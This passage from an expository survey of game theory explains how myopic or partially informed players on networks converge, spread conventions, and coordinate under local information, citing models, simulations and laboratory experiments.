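Convergence on long lines can be slow even without a reshuffle. On a line of 101 players with δ = 0.5, play took between 3,500 and 5,000 rounds to reach the only equilibrium. If people reconsidered once a month, this would take roughly 300 to 400 years, so the full-information equilibrium would be correct as a long-run prediction but not very useful.

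The network's eigenvalues aren't enough to predict the speed of play. A star with four outer players has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four players plus one player with no links. Near δ = 0.5, play becomes much slower on the ring but not on the star.

The type of game matters too. *On the Convergence Time in Graphical Games* (Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) considers rounds in which every player moves once, one at a time, in the order that slows convergence most. In the best-shot game, play settles within two rounds on any network. After the first round, no two neighbours both own the book, because whichever moved later would have borrowed it. In the second round, the owners have no reason to change, and anyone still without access to a copy buys one.

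Other games are slower because each player's right choice depends on players far away. Information that passes between neighbours can travel at most T links in T rounds, so no rule can find such a choice quickly. Hirvonen and colleagues prove that if players want to differ from most of their neighbours, the time needed grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of players. They also consider players who each want a colour that none of their neighbours has, much as radio stations want a free frequency. If there are more colours than any player has neighbours, one round is enough. Otherwise, one player's switch can force the next player to switch, and so on across the network, and the worst-case time grows in proportion to the number of players.

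### Games with nowhere to settle, and players who see only some neighbours

*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) studies yes-or-no choices in networks with three types of players. Conformists want to do what most of their neighbours do, rebels want to do the opposite, and stubborn players never change their choice.

Suppose a rebel has three neighbours: a stubborn player who always chooses yes, another who always chooses no, and a conformist with no other links. The two stubborn players cancel out, so the rebel wants to differ from the conformist, while the conformist wants to match the rebel. Whatever they choose, one of them will want to switch, even if they take turns. In equilibrium both choose at random, but myopic updating doesn't lead there.

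Cao and colleagues prove that if the types are scattered at random over a large, sparse random network, it will almost certainly contain a group like this, and so will have no pure equilibrium. This matters less than it seems to, because the conformist and the rebel in the group can keep switching without affecting anyone else. The conformist has no other links, and the rebel's other neighbours never change. Whole populations are less likely to cycle. In an approximation that treats every player of a type as having the same mix of neighbours, they can cycle only if there are many links between conformists and rebels. If there were 100 links among conformists and 100 among rebels, cycling would require more than 200 links between the two groups.

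In another version of the model, players see each neighbour's choice with some probability below 1 and best-respond to the choices they see. Consider a conformist with two neighbours who choose yes and one who chooses no. If she could see all three, she would stay with yes. If she sees each of them with probability 1/2, then one time in eight she will see only the neighbour who chooses no, and switch to no.

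Under these conditions, choices last only if they are right whichever neighbours a player sees. Conformists must agree with all their neighbours, and rebels with none. Cao and colleagues show that at most one pattern of choices can meet this test, and that none can if any conformist is linked to a rebel. If such a pattern exists, players reach it from any starting point. If not, they keep switching forever, but the long-run share of time they spend in each pattern doesn't depend on where they began. Both results hold whether players move together or in turn.

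Partial observation therefore changes the predicted long-run outcome as well as the timing, because players can no longer stay at many of the full-information equilibria. Average behaviour may be more predictable. In simulations with 1,000 players and no pure equilibrium, the average was similar whether players saw each neighbour 10% or 50% of the time.

### Working out the network from neighbours' actions

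Players who reason more can treat their neighbours' actions as evidence about the rest of the network. *Learning Networks* (Chaudhuri, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours and their neighbours' actions. These players update their beliefs about the network correctly after every stage, but they are still myopic, choosing each action only for its immediate payoff.

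In the earlier three-player game, player 2 couldn't tell whether players 1 and 3 were linked. If player 2 sees that player 1 chose 1.8 rather than 1.4 in the first stage, it knows that they are linked, and in the second stage it chooses 1.43, as it would under full information.

In larger networks this takes more stages. In stage two, players use what their neighbours knew at the start. In stage three, they also use what their neighbours' neighbours knew, and so on. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that everyone acts as if fully informed by stage d + 1 at the latest, where d is the diameter, the largest distance between any two players in any of the possible networks. If the five-player line is the longest possible network, d is 4, so this happens by stage five. By that stage, players at λ = 0.45 who only respond to last round's efforts have passed on just 31% of a change from one end of the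 line to the other.

Players can act as if fully informed without knowing the network. Once a player has nothing more to learn, all the networks it still considers possible must imply the same actions for its neighbours, because otherwise it could rule some out by watching its neighbours. It therefore predicts their actions correctly and makes the full-information choice. In the linear effort game, players usually learn the network as well, because different networks nearly always lead to different efforts.

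The proof needs several things to be true:

- There are finitely many possible networks, and everybody knows how likely each one is.
- Payoffs depend only on a player's own action, its links and its neighbours' actions.
- The game has exactly one equilibrium at every stage.
- Players see their neighbours' actions exactly.
- The network stays the same while they learn.

Players must also be able to work out what everyone else would do given anything they might have learned so far, which the villagers in Karnataka could hardly do.

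The assumption that players observe their neighbours' efforts exactly is also demanding. With λ = 0.25 and bᵢ = 1, player 2's equilibrium effort is 1.846 on a line of five and 1.854 on a line of six. Player 1 would have to notice this 0.4% difference to tell which line it was on, though a difference this small hardly affects player 1's own best choice.

All this reasoning has two advantages. Players reach the equilibrium in a finite number of stages instead of only approaching it, and they don't overshoot, because their choices at each stage are already an equilibrium given what they know. For example, residents of the three flats with δ = 0.6 would choose 0.45 straight away if they knew they were the only three. But in an effort game with weak interaction, players who know nothing about the network and respond only to last month's efforts will approach the same equilibrium.

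### Settling on a false belief

Battigalli and colleagues showed that players who see only their own payoffs can stay inactive because of a false belief. This is an example of a selfconfirming equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given their beliefs and nothing they see contradicts those beliefs. Every Nash equilibrium is selfconfirming, but a game can have many other selfconfirming equilibria.

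In the five-player line with λ = 0.25 and bᵢ = 1, player 3 might wrongly believe that its neighbours hinder it so much that any effort would lower its payoff. It then chooses zero, although its best response would be 1.67, with a payoff of about 1.39. Players 1 and 2 respond only to each other and choose 1.33 each, instead of the full-information equilibrium values of 1.46 and 1.85. Because player 3 stays at zero, a change in player 5's circumstances never affects player 1, however long they play.

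Players can fall into this trap even if they all start out active. Under myopic updating, the number of inactive players never falls. Battigalli and colleagues give an example with four players, some of whom help their neighbours while others harm them. It has one Nash equilibrium, in which all four are active, and 16 selfconfirming equilibria. The players reach the Nash equilibrium from one set of initial beliefs, but from another, player 3 becomes inactive after two rounds and stays inactive, although a small effort would make player 3 better off.

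Players can get stuck at zero effort only if they think that others might harm them. A worker who knows that her colleagues' efforts can only help her, and who gains something from working alone, would never choose zero.

Active players can also be wrong if they benefit from everybody's activity as well as their neighbours'. A social media user, for example, may enjoy the site more when it is busy but attribute this to her own followers. Battigalli and colleagues work through an example with three players in a line, who all think that everyone is linked to everyone and overestimate how much of their payoff comes from their neighbours. The players settle on activity levels of 1.57, 1.68 and 1.57, more than ten times the Nash equilibrium levels of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.13. When they become more active, their payoffs change in a way that seems to confirm their belief, so they have no reason to reduce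 their activity.

A little foresight is enough to escape the inactivity trap. If player 3 on the five-player line tried an effort of 0.01 for one round, it would expect to lose almost nothing, and the resulting payoff would reveal its neighbours' influence exactly. A strictly myopic player won't do this, because it expects a loss and ignores the future value of what it might learn. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves a much more general result of this kind. Its players belong to large populations, meet at random and see only how their own encounters turn out. As they become more patient and live longer, their long-run behaviour approaches Nash equilibrium. The result doesn't directly cover people who deal with the same few neighbours for years, since they may also experiment to influence them.

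### Which outcomes local observation rules out

Players can rule out some outcomes by watching others and some by reasoning about them. FayazBakhsh and Fazli (2026), in *Who Observes Whom*, combine the two in network rationalizability. They assume that all players know the payoffs, who observes whom, and that everyone is rational, and that they know the others know all this too. A set of outcomes is "self-sustaining" if, in each of them, every player's choice is a best response to some outcome in the same set that matches everything the player sees, including its own choice. An outcome is possible if it belongs to such a set.

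Suppose two neighbours play the best-shot game and neither can see what the other does. Both might buy the book, each expecting the other not to, or neither might buy, each expecting the other to. If each can see the other's choice, neither outcome is possible, because at least one player would be making an obvious mistake. It is also enough for only one player to see the other's choice, provided the player being watched doesn't randomise.

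FayazBakhsh and Fazli prove that removing observation links never shrinks the set of possible outcomes. A player who sees less can rule out less, so any belief that justified their choice before still does. The set ranges from exactly the Nash equilibria, when everybody sees everybody, to all the outcomes that rational players could reach by reasoning alone, when nobody sees anybody.

In their model, anyone's action can affect anyone's payoff. If payoffs instead depend only on a player's own action and those of neighbours it can see, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria, just as if everybody could see the whole network. FayazBakhsh and Fazli don't state this stronger result, but it can be inferred from their definition. Any outcome that matches what a player sees must give that player the same payoffs as the true outcome, so a best response to one is a best response to the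 other. This holds for every player, whatever players know about each other's rationality.

But the inference only identifies where players could settle, and they may never get there. The residents of the three flats with δ = 0.6 can see everything that affects them, and the only point where they could settle is 0.45 each. Yet if they always adjust their heating at the same time, they can swing between 0 and 1 forever.

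## Which choice takes over when there are several equilibria and players react only to neighbours?

In a game with only one equilibrium, myopic players who watch their neighbours often reach it eventually. If there are several equilibria, the outcome depends on each player's initial choice and on the shape of the network.

Suppose each player chooses one of two messaging apps, A or B, to use with all their neighbours. For each neighbour, a player earns 2 if both use A, 3 if both use B and 0 if they use different apps. If a share p of a player's neighbours use B, the player earns an average of 3p per neighbour by using B and 2(1 − p) by using A, so B is better when p is above 0.4. Everyone using A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone using B.

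### Two B players on a line, four on a grid

On a very long line of these players, everyone uses A except two adjacent players who use B. Each of those two has one B neighbour out of two, or 50%, so both keep B. The A players next to them also have one B neighbour out of two, so they switch in round one. Their outer neighbours switch in round two, and a player 1,000 links from the nearer original B player switches in round 1,000. After t rounds, 2 + 2t players use B.

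As in the earlier example of one committed buyer on a line, the change doesn't weaken with distance. Two players determine what everyone on the line ends up using, even though no one looks past their neighbours or thinks ahead.

A single B player does not guarantee that B takes over. If everyone updates simultaneously, the lone player's neighbours switch to B, while the lone player, who has no B neighbours, switches back to A. The two apps then alternate along a widening stretch of the line. If players revise one at a time, B dies out if the lone player revises before either neighbour, and spreads otherwise.

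On a square grid, everyone has four neighbours, so a player needs at least two B neighbours to prefer B. In a two-by-two block of B players surrounded by A players, each member has two B neighbours and earns 6 by playing B, compared with 4 by playing A, so the block survives. But each A player next to the block has only one B neighbour and would earn 3 instead of 6 by switching, so B doesn't spread.

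A bigger block does not help B spread, because anyone outside the smallest rectangle containing all the B players has at most one neighbour inside it. Nobody outside ever switches, even if the rectangle holds a million people. B could spread across the grid only if one B neighbour out of four were enough to make a player switch, which would require a payoff of more than 6 for matching on B.

### The contagion threshold

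*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) extends this analysis to any connected network with infinitely many players and a cap on how many neighbours each has. A player adopts a new choice when at least a share q of their neighbours have adopted it. The contagion threshold is the largest q at which some finite group of adopters can convert everyone by myopic updating. It is 1/2 on the line and 1/4 on the grid, so app B, with a q of 0.4, can spread from a finite group to everyone on the line but not on the grid.

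Having more neighbours can make it easier or harder for B to spread. If players on the grid also interact with their diagonal neighbours, giving each player eight, the threshold rises to 3/8, which is still slightly too low for B to take over. If they interact with the 24 people within two steps in each direction, the threshold is 5/12, or about 0.42, and B can take over from a large enough starting group. In a hierarchy where everyone has one superior and 19 subordinates, the threshold is only 1/20, so for B to take over, the payoff from matching on B would have to be 19 times the payoff from matching on A.

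The hierarchy has by far the lowest threshold, although everyone in it is within a few links of a huge number of people. In the effort game, having so many people nearby made distant changes matter more. Morris explains that it has the opposite effect here because a choice that spreads fast reaches people who have few links with each other and so can't support each other in making it. He proves that the threshold is close to 1/2 if the number of people within k steps grows more slowly than exponentially and neighbourhoods are similar enough across the network.

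A few long-distance links needn't stop a choice from spreading. If everyone on a line has 100 nearby contacts and about four more through a hierarchy laid over the line, the threshold is still at least 0.48.

No network has a threshold above 1/2. Suppose players adopt a choice only if more than half of their neighbours have, and count the links between adopters and non-adopters. The count starts finite if the initial group of adopters is finite. More than half of each new adopter's links go to existing adopters, so each switch removes more links from the count than it adds. The count falls by at least one every time and can't go below zero, so the choice must stop spreading. App A needs 60% of a player's neighbours, so a finite group of A players can never convert an infinite population of B players in any network.

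Closely knit groups can stop B from spreading. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. If a group uses A and every member has more than 60% of their neighbours inside, none of them will ever see 40% of their neighbours using B. On the grid, the players on one side of a straight line form such a group, because even those at the edge have three of their four neighbours on their own side. When players stand in a line, the person at the end of any group has only half of their neighbours inside it, so no group can resist B. Morris proves that only cohesive groups can stop B. If no finite group can spread B to everyone, the population outside any finite group contains a group cohesive enough to resist.

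Both apps can therefore coexist. On the grid, an equilibrium with both apps in use exists for any q between 1/4 and 3/4.

*Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants shared a goal but had only noisy, local information. Groups agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local links, and small clusters of participants held on to incorrect beliefs.

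The shape of the border between two groups can also decide the outcome. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated myopic best response on a grid where everyone has eight neighbours. For a choice like B, a straight border stalls because an A player beside it has only three B neighbours. But if the border has a step, the A player in the corner of the step has four B neighbours and switches. This moves the step along by one, and B can gain a whole row this way. Players inside a cluster could not tell from their own neighbours whether its borders were about to stall.

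### Occasional mistakes

In the models so far, somebody had to be using B at the start. Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) and a paper by Lawrence Blume from the same year let players occasionally choose the worse option, by mistake or as an experiment. Neither convention then lasts forever, but the population may spend far more time following one than the other.

When mistakes are rare and there are two options, the favoured convention is the one that becomes a player's best choice when less than half of their neighbours choose it, here B. Economists call this option risk-dominant because it is the better choice for someone who thinks each neighbour is equally likely to choose either. The other option can still give a higher payoff if everyone chooses it.

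The risk-dominant option wins in the long run even without local interaction, but this can take an extremely long time. Suppose 101 players all interact with each other, revise in every period and make a mistake 1% of the time. About 40 of them have to choose B by mistake in the same period to leave the A convention, while about 60 have to choose A by mistake to leave the B convention. The move to B is therefore much more likely than the move back, but it would still take more than 10⁵⁰ periods on average. Ellison concludes that history largely determines what people do in large populations of this kind.

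On a ring where each player interacts with one neighbour on either side, B spreads to everyone once two adjacent players choose it by mistake. With 101 players, this happens about once every 100 periods, and B then reaches everyone within 50 periods. Play would return to A only if about half of the players made a mistake at once.

A larger ring doesn't take longer to switch to B. With a million players, about 100 adjacent pairs make a mistake in every period, and B spreads from all of them at once. The wait depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of this literature, gives the wait as roughly 1/εᵏ for small ε, where ε is the error rate and k is the number of neighbours on each side.

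Mistakes also let B spread across the grid, where it can't spread on its own. If two players at opposite corners of a small square choose B by mistake, the other two corners have two B neighbours each and may switch too, which creates the two-by-two block. One more mistake beside the block can then convert all the players along that side, because each in turn has one B neighbour in the block and another next to them. The mistakes don't have to happen at the same time, since the block survives until the next mistake. Weidenholzer gives the waiting time as roughly 1/ε², again regardless of population size. In Blume's model, also on a grid, players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them, and the risk-dominant convention still wins in the long run.

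Local interaction also makes the prediction less sensitive to assumptions about mistakes. Suppose A players make mistakes with probability ε² instead of ε. If all 101 players interact with each other, 40 mistakes by A players are now as unlikely as 80 were before, so the long-run prediction switches from B to A. On a large ring, leaving A takes the equivalent of a few mistakes, while leaving B takes a number that grows with the population, so the prediction remains B.

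With three options, local interaction can change which convention wins as well as how fast it does so. Weidenholzer discusses an example by the economist Peyton Young, with these payoffs for each meeting:

| Own choice | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y | Other chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If everyone interacts with everyone, it takes mistakes by 2/5 of the population to get from Y to X, but only 3/8 to get from X to Y. The move from X to Y needs fewer mistakes because it can go through Z. Once more than 3/8 of the players have chosen Z by mistake, Y is the best response for everyone else, so Y is the long-run convention. On a ring, a player with one X neighbour and one Y neighbour earns 13 from X and 12 from Y, so X can spread from a single player through a population of Y players. A few players who choose Z by mistake can't move the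 ring from X to Y in the same way, because any players who switch to Y later return to X, and X is therefore the long-run convention.

Fast convergence doesn't prove that a choice has spread from far away. Morris points to another result of Young's, that convergence is just as fast if everyone belongs to some small, close-knit group, even if contagion between groups is impossible. Each group can then switch because of its own members' mistakes. If a whole town adopts B within a year, B may have spread from one household or started separately in hundreds of groups.

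*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies random networks in which players differ in the share of neighbours they need before they will coordinate. Full coordination can be the most stable outcome in the long run, but players who best-respond without mistakes get trapped in one of many equilibria with little coordination. The number of these equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players.

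### More links or fewer errors

Most of these results concern the limit in which mistakes almost disappear. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, keep the error rate above zero. In each period one randomly chosen player revises. Applied to the two apps, their rule is that the player chooses B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βD))

where D is how much more B would earn than A from all the player's neighbours together, and β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the choice approaches a best response.

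Wang and colleagues prove that the long-run probability of everybody making the risk-dominant choice rises with β and with each link added to the network. They also show that in a network of N players with K links each, this probability is at least sᴺ, where s is the probability that a player whose neighbours are evenly split makes the risk-dominant choice.

An s of 99.5% is therefore enough for 20 players to all be on B at least 90% of the time. With the payoffs of the two apps, D is K/2 for a player with evenly split neighbours, so β must be about 5.2 if everyone has two links but only about 1.0 if everyone has ten. Players with more links have more at stake in each decision, so they can be less sensitive to payoffs and still choose well. This relies on payoffs adding up across neighbours; if players cared about their average payoff per neighbour, the bound would not improve with K.

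This is compatible with Ellison's result that small neighbourhoods are better, because Wang and colleagues calculate the share of time players spend in the risk-dominant convention over the very long run, whereas Ellison studies how soon they first reach it. If 101 players all interact with each other, they may hardly ever leave B once they reach it, but still not reach it within any relevant period.

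### Copying successful neighbours

Instead of using myopic best response, people might follow another simple rule and copy whichever neighbour is doing best. This requires them to see their neighbours' payoffs, but they don't need to understand the game.

The two rules can favour opposite outcomes in a stag hunt, a game in which the option with the highest potential payoff is risky. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) uses a version in which two neighbours earn 5 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 1 and the hare hunter 4. Stag is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of a player's neighbours hunt stag, so hare is risk-dominant, although everyone would earn more if all hunted stag.

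Suppose players stand in a long line and each interacts with two neighbours on either side. A large block of stag hunters meets a large block of hare hunters:

| Player | Total payoff | Next choice, best response | Next choice, copying the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter, third from the border | 20 | stag | stag |
| Stag hunter, second from the border | 16 | stag | stag |
| Stag hunter at the border | 12 | hare | stag |
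| Hare hunter at the border | 14 | hare | stag |
| Hare hunter, second from the border | 13 | hare | hare |
| Hare hunter, third from the border | 12 | hare | hare |

When players choose the best response to their neighbours, hare hunting spreads by one player per round. If they copy others instead, stag hunting spreads at that rate, because the hare hunter at the border sees a stag hunter two places away earning 16. Four adjacent stag hunters are enough to start the spread of stag hunting.

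The hare hunter who copies the stag hunters earns less at first, 12 instead of 14, but then earns 16 and later 20 as the border moves on. Copying leads players who don't look ahead at all to an outcome that far-sighted players might have aimed for. If each player interacts with only one neighbour on either side, the border doesn't move, because the nearest hare hunter can see only the stag hunter at the border, who is doing badly.

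Roca and colleagues found that the effect of a network's shape depends on the rule players follow. When half the players started with each option and everyone used best response, the final outcome was hardly affected by whether the network was a grid, a random network or one with large hubs. When players copied each other, the network mattered a great deal, and networks in which people's neighbours were also linked to each other tended to favour stag.

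### What people do in the laboratory

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, analysed data from a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks and found that 96% of decisions were myopic best responses. The other 4% were partly systematic. People deviated less often when doing so reduced their payoff more, and some people deviated more than others.

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, report the same 96% for 260 participants in groups of 20. The data may overlap, so this may not be independent confirmation. In the first of their two studies, 120 people were placed in ring networks, with two neighbours on each side, and chose red or blue 150 times. They earned 1 point for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own assigned colour. Half were assigned red and half blue,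 arranged so that everyone had two neighbours of each type.

With a bonus of 1, a person whose neighbours all choose their assigned colours earns 3 by choosing their own assigned colour and 2 by switching. If everybody always best-responded, the colours would stay mixed. But all three groups quickly settled on a single colour and kept it until the end. As few as two deviations can start this, because they can leave someone nearby with three of their four neighbours on the other colour. With a bonus of 3, the colours stayed mixed in all three groups, because three neighbours were no longer enough to make anyone switch.

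So a theory that correctly described 96% of individual choices wrongly predicted the outcome in the groups with the small bonus. Participants saw only their four neighbours' most recent choices and didn't know the shape of the network, yet deviations on one side of the ring could change what people did on the other.

Mäs and Helbing estimate a β of 1.5 per point from all the decisions, which implies that people choose the worse colour about 18% of the time when it earns them 1 point less, but only about 1% of the time when it earns them 3 points less. Some deviations looked deliberate. One participant, for example, kept choosing their own colour against their immediate interest.

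The 96% figure is weaker evidence about people's natural habits than it seems. Mäs and Helbing wanted participants to best-respond, so they withheld the information needed to copy successful neighbours or plan ahead, such as other people's payoffs and the number of rounds. Many of the decisions were also easy, because once a group has settled on a colour, someone who repeats their last choice without thinking will match the best response almost every time.

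Other experiments fit the theory less well. Antonioni and colleagues had 80 students play a stag hunt in groups of 20. Each player had five neighbours, either in a random network or in a cliquish one, where four of the five belonged to the player's own clique. Contrary to simulations, the students did not coordinate on stag more often in the cliquish network. They also did not follow pure myopic best response, and the simulations matched the laboratory results only once the simulated players used the rule that the students had followed.

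Antonioni and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by My and others in which groups of eight people were arranged in rings. These groups settled on the risk-dominant option more often than groups in which everyone interacted with everyone, as Ellison's theory predicts, but they still often reached the higher-paying option. A form of copying fitted the ring players' choices better than best response did.

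Experience seems to matter more than the network in some games. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports that experienced subjects coordinated on the higher-paying option even though it was riskier, and that the network made no difference to how often inexperienced groups did so. Subjects' reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that mistakes push groups towards the risk-dominant option. Antonioni and colleagues found that people strongly tended to start with stag, and more so as they came to understand the game. If nearly everyone starts with stag, myopic best response will usually keep them there, at least until enough mistakes occur close together.

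## Does seeing further into the network help players coordinate?

People who see only their neighbours often fail to coordinate on the best outcome. Whether seeing further helps them depends on the network and on what they are trying to agree about. On some networks, players who can see hundreds of links in each direction do no better than those who see only their neighbours.

### A risk that pays only if every neighbour takes it

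Suppose farmers along an endless road can each plant a new crop. The crop succeeds only if the region's climate suits it and both neighbours plant it too, because neighbours share harvesting machines. Success earns α, failure costs β, and keeping the old crop earns 0. The climate is equally likely to be good or bad. Each farmer has a test plot that correctly indicates the climate with probability p. Before choosing, every farmer learns the test results from all farms within r links.

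This is an example of the game that Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study. A farmer who thinks the crop will succeed with probability x expects to earn αx − β(1 − x) by planting it. This is zero or more if x is at least

q = β/(α + β)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, for example, farmers need to be 80% confident.

A large r makes farmers almost certain about the climate. If p = 0.7 and r = 100, a farmer sees 201 results, and in a good climate about 141 of them will be good. The odds that the climate is good are then more than 10²⁹ to 1. But the farmer must also be confident that both neighbours will plant, and their decisions depend on how confident they are about their own neighbours.

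Rospuskova and colleagues build up the necessary beliefs one level at a time:

- At level one, a farmer thinks the climate is good with probability at least q.
- At level two, a farmer thinks, with probability at least q, that the climate is good and every neighbour is at level one.
- At level three, a farmer thinks, with probability at least q, that the climate is good and every neighbour is at level two.

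A farmer who passes every level, without end, has "network q-belief". In symbols, let H be a good climate, and let Bᵢ(E) be the set of results after which farmer i thinks that E has a probability of at least q. Let Cᵢ⁰ contain all possible results. Then the results that pass level n are

Cᵢⁿ = Bᵢ(H and Cⱼⁿ⁻¹ for every neighbour j)

Network q-belief, Cᵢ, consists of the results that pass all levels. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that

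Cᵢ = Bᵢ(H and Cⱼ for every neighbour j)

There is an equilibrium in which each farmer plants the new crop exactly when they have network q-belief, and no other equilibrium has more planting. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody plants, because a farmer whose neighbours keep the old crop is sure to lose β by planting.

### Why a wider view doesn't help on a line

Two neighbours on the road see the same results, except for one each at the far edge of their view. Rospuskova and colleagues use the term "information boundary" for the signals that one player sees and a neighbour doesn't. On a line, this boundary contains one signal, however large r is.

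One unseen signal is enough to prevent coordination. Suppose r = 1, so each farmer sees only their own result and their two neighbours' results, and let p = 0.7 and q = 0.8.

- If farmer 4 sees three bad results, she doesn't plant.
- Suppose farmer 3 sees bad results at farms 3 and 4. He can't see farm 5. Even in a good climate, there is a 30% chance that farm 5's result is bad, and farmer 4 then sees three bad results. Farmer 3 is therefore at most 70% confident that farmer 4 will plant, so he doesn't plant.
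- Suppose farmer 2 sees a bad result at farm 3. There is a 30% chance that farm 4's result is bad too, in which case farmer 3 won't plant. So farmer 2 doesn't plant.
- Farmer 1 can't see farm 3. There is a 30% chance that its result is bad, in which case farmer 2 won't plant. So farmer 1 doesn't plant, even if all three results she can see are good.

Every farmer on the road is in the same position as farmer 1, so nobody plants. With a larger radius, the argument takes 2r + 1 steps instead of three, but each step still involves one unseen result and a 30% doubt. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that on a line, for any r, the safe action is the only equilibrium choice whenever q is greater than p. Seeing more test plots doesn't change this condition, but more accurate plots could, since at p = 0.9 the theorem no longer rules out planting for farmers who need to be 80% confident.

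Rospuskova and colleagues compare their argument to the "electronic mail game", which the economist Ariel Rubinstein described in 1989. Two players' computers automatically confirm each other's messages, but any message may get lost. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether that message or the reply to it was lost, and this doubt rules out a risky joint action however many messages got through. On the road, distance corresponds to the number of messages.

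The same argument applies to a finite road. With 100 farmers in a line, it rules out planting at every radius up to 49. At a radius of 99, everyone sees the same 100 results, so farmers can all plant whenever those results are good enough. A policy of gradually widening people's view could therefore seem useless for a long time before it worked.

The theorem also covers networks that contain a "bottleneck", a path along which each player sees at most m signals that the previous player didn't. The path must be long enough that the players at its two ends see no signals in common. In such a network, nobody takes the risk if q is greater than 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At p = 0.7, this limit is 0.7 for m = 1, 0.91 for m = 2 and 0.97 for m = 3, so a bottleneck rules out risk-taking over a smaller range of q as m increases.

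One bottleneck is enough because the risky action requires every neighbour to join in. If one player never takes the risk, its neighbours never do, nor do their neighbours, and so on. So if r = 10 and q is greater than p, attaching a dead-end chain of 22 players to an endless grid stops everyone on the grid from taking the risk, however far they are from the chain. This would change if the crop needed only most neighbours to plant it, since a farmer could then plant despite one reluctant neighbour.

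Reaching this conclusion also takes many steps of reasoning. Suppose the farmer who sees 141 good results out of 201 starts by assuming that anyone who is 80% confident of a good climate will plant. Everyone up to 39 links away shares enough of her results to be that confident, whatever their other results show. She therefore has to reason at least 41 steps before she finds a reason not to plant, whereas only about a fifth of Kneeland's subjects in the ring games reasoned even three steps beyond their own payoffs. If all the farmers reasoned only a few steps from this starting point, nearly all of them would plant and profit in a good climate, so they would do better than the perfectly rational players of the theory.

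### Why a grid is different

If the farms are instead on an endless square grid, each farmer has four neighbours and sees a diamond-shaped area. A neighbour's diamond contains 2r + 1 results that the farmer can't see, or 101 at r = 50. With p = 0.7 and a good climate, about 71 of these will be good, and the chance that fewer than half are good is only about 0.001%. The farmer can therefore predict their total well. On the line, the farmer has to guess a single result, and gets no better at guessing it as r grows.

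A good total isn't enough for the proof, because a cluster of bad results on one side of a farmer's diamond could fill much of the view of another farmer further along, who would then not plant. Rospuskova and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule, under which a farmer plants only if good results are common enough in every large region that some group of farmers can all see. On the grid, these regions are tilted rectangles.

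If your results pass this test, your neighbour's can fail it only when some strip of farms that your neighbour sees and you don't has unusually few good results. These strips get longer in proportion to r, so the chance that a given strip is this bad falls exponentially with r. The number of regions to check grows no faster than the fourth power of 2r + 1, too slowly to offset this fall. So for large r, farmers whose results pass the test are confident that their neighbours' results pass it too.

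In the equilibrium with the most planting, the probability that a given farmer plants in a good climate therefore approaches 1 as r grows, for any q below 1. In a bad climate, farmers almost always keep the old crop. Rospuskova and colleagues call this "network common learning" and prove that it also occurs on higher-dimensional grids and other networks with large information boundaries. But the equilibrium in which nobody plants still exists on the grid, and the theorem is no reason to expect farmers to avoid it.

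The radius may also have to be very large. At p = 0.7, the proof's bound on the chance that a neighbour fails the test is useless until r exceeds 85,000, when each farmer's diamond contains more than 14 billion farms. The bound is crude, so coordination probably becomes possible at a far smaller radius, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

Another weakness is the assumption that players share their signals truthfully. No farmer loses when more neighbours plant, and a farmer who decides to plant needs all of them to do so. Farmers with bad results therefore have some reason to report good ones, and if many did, the reports would be of little use.

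The overlap between players' information also matters in an earlier model of risky coordination. In *Coordination with Local Information*, Dahleh, Tsitsiklis and Zoumpoulis (2016) show that there are several equilibria if a group of players shares no signals with outsiders and the players' views are nested, so that each player sees everything the previous one sees. The set of equilibria shrinks as information becomes more decentralised. On the line, neighbours' views overlap almost completely but are not nested.

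### Choosing between two equally good conventions

Players on a line do much better when they only have to break a tie. In *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026) study people who want to match their neighbours but don't care which of two conventions they all follow, such as which side of a path to walk on. These players have no climate to learn about, and they can send messages to anyone within r links before choosing. Hutchcroft and colleagues consider only strategies that treat the two options alike, because there would be no problem to solve if everyone already favoured the left.

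On a line, the players can divide into blocks of 2r + 1. The player in the middle of each block tosses a coin and privately tells the rest of the block which side to use. A player at the edge of a block knows what her neighbour inside the block will do. She has a 50% chance of matching her neighbour outside it whatever she does, so she has no reason to disobey.

One link in every 2r + 1 crosses between blocks, and the two players it joins clash half the time. About 2.4% of neighbouring pairs therefore clash at r = 10, and about 0.5% at r = 50. On a square grid, where the blocks are squares with r + 1 players on each side, the figures are 4.5% and 1%. The grid is slightly worse than the line at breaking ties, although it is much better for the farmers.

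No strategy can do better than these blocks on a long ring that divides evenly into them. Two players 2r + 1 links apart receive no messages from the same people, so their choices are independent and differ half the time. When their choices differ, at least one pair of neighbours between them clashes. Every stretch of 2r + 1 links therefore averages at least half a clash, which is what the blocks achieve.

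Blocks work well on any network that splits into small communities when only a few links are removed. Mathematicians call such networks amenable. A network is (ε, r)-amenable if its players can be divided into connected communities, each with a member within r links of all the others, so that at most a share ε of all links run between communities. If each community follows its leader's coin toss, at most a share ε/2 of neighbouring pairs clash on average.

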